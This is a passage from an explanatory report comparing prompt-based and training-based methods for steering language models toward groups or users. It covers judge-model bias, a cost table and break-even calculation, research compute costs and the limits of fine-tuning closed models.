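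A second judge helps less with biases that most models share, because companies train their models on much of the same text. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges rated the same material inconsistently across languages, especially in languages with little training text. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends checking judges' ratings against people's, particularly on perspectives the judge may have learned little about. To check ratings of responses meant to represent rural teachers, researchers would ask rural teachers whether the responses represent them.

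### What each side costs

| Method | Before use | For each query | Adding a group or user | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | Test the wording | Short prompt | Write the name | Works |
| Examples in the prompt | Collect answers, test the layout | Long prompt | Collect answers | Works |
| One shared trained model | Collect many groups' answers, train once | Short prompt, or long with examples | Write the name or add examples | Only if the company offers suitable training |
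| Separate trained model for each user | Collect data and train for every user | Short prompt, with the right model loaded | Train again | Only if the company offers suitable training |
| Trained selector | Collect and score drafts, train the selector | Many drafts | Train again if each user has a separate selector | Works |

Training costs more at the start, while a long prompt adds a cost to every query. The number of queries at which the two cost the same is

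extra starting cost of training / amount training saves on each query

Suppose training a small model costs $600 more than preparing a prompt, and each query costs $0.001 with the small model and $0.005 with a long prompt for a stronger one. Training pays for itself after 600 / 0.004 = 150,000 queries. Asking 500 questions for each of 22 groups takes 11,000 queries, so prompting would be much cheaper. A busy chatbot could pass 150,000 queries in a day. Some companies charge less when many queries begin with the same text, which raises the break-even point if all users share the same examples.

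Research costs can exceed the cost of one training run, because finding a good method takes many attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that repeating all the experiments in their study of steering would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $3,000 to $4,000. Paying people to answer a survey may cost more than the computing, but this cost is the same for prompting and training if both need the answers. A method avoids it only if it uses a label or an existing dataset instead.

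Zhang and He warn that separate reward models for each user could be difficult to deploy at scale, and each model needs enough data from its user. By contrast, a shared model given in-context examples can serve a new group without further training.

Reusing scores can also reduce the number of requests that prompting needs. With six moral values, the method by Adams and colleagues takes six requests per scenario if the model gives one set of scores per value. Those scores cover all 117,649 possible combinations of targets in their test. A prompt that describes one user's targets needs a new request for every combination, so it takes more requests than their method once there are more than six combinations.

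Closed models limit what outsiders can train. Their owners may offer fine-tuning for some models, but a service that accepts only example responses can't directly train answer probabilities to match a group's percentages. Researchers can still train a selector to choose among a closed model's drafts, or train an open model instead. If they train an open model, the two sides no longer use the same model, so the comparison becomes one about budgets. When a better model comes out, researchers can test an existing prompt on it the same day, but they have to pay for another training run to fine-tune it.
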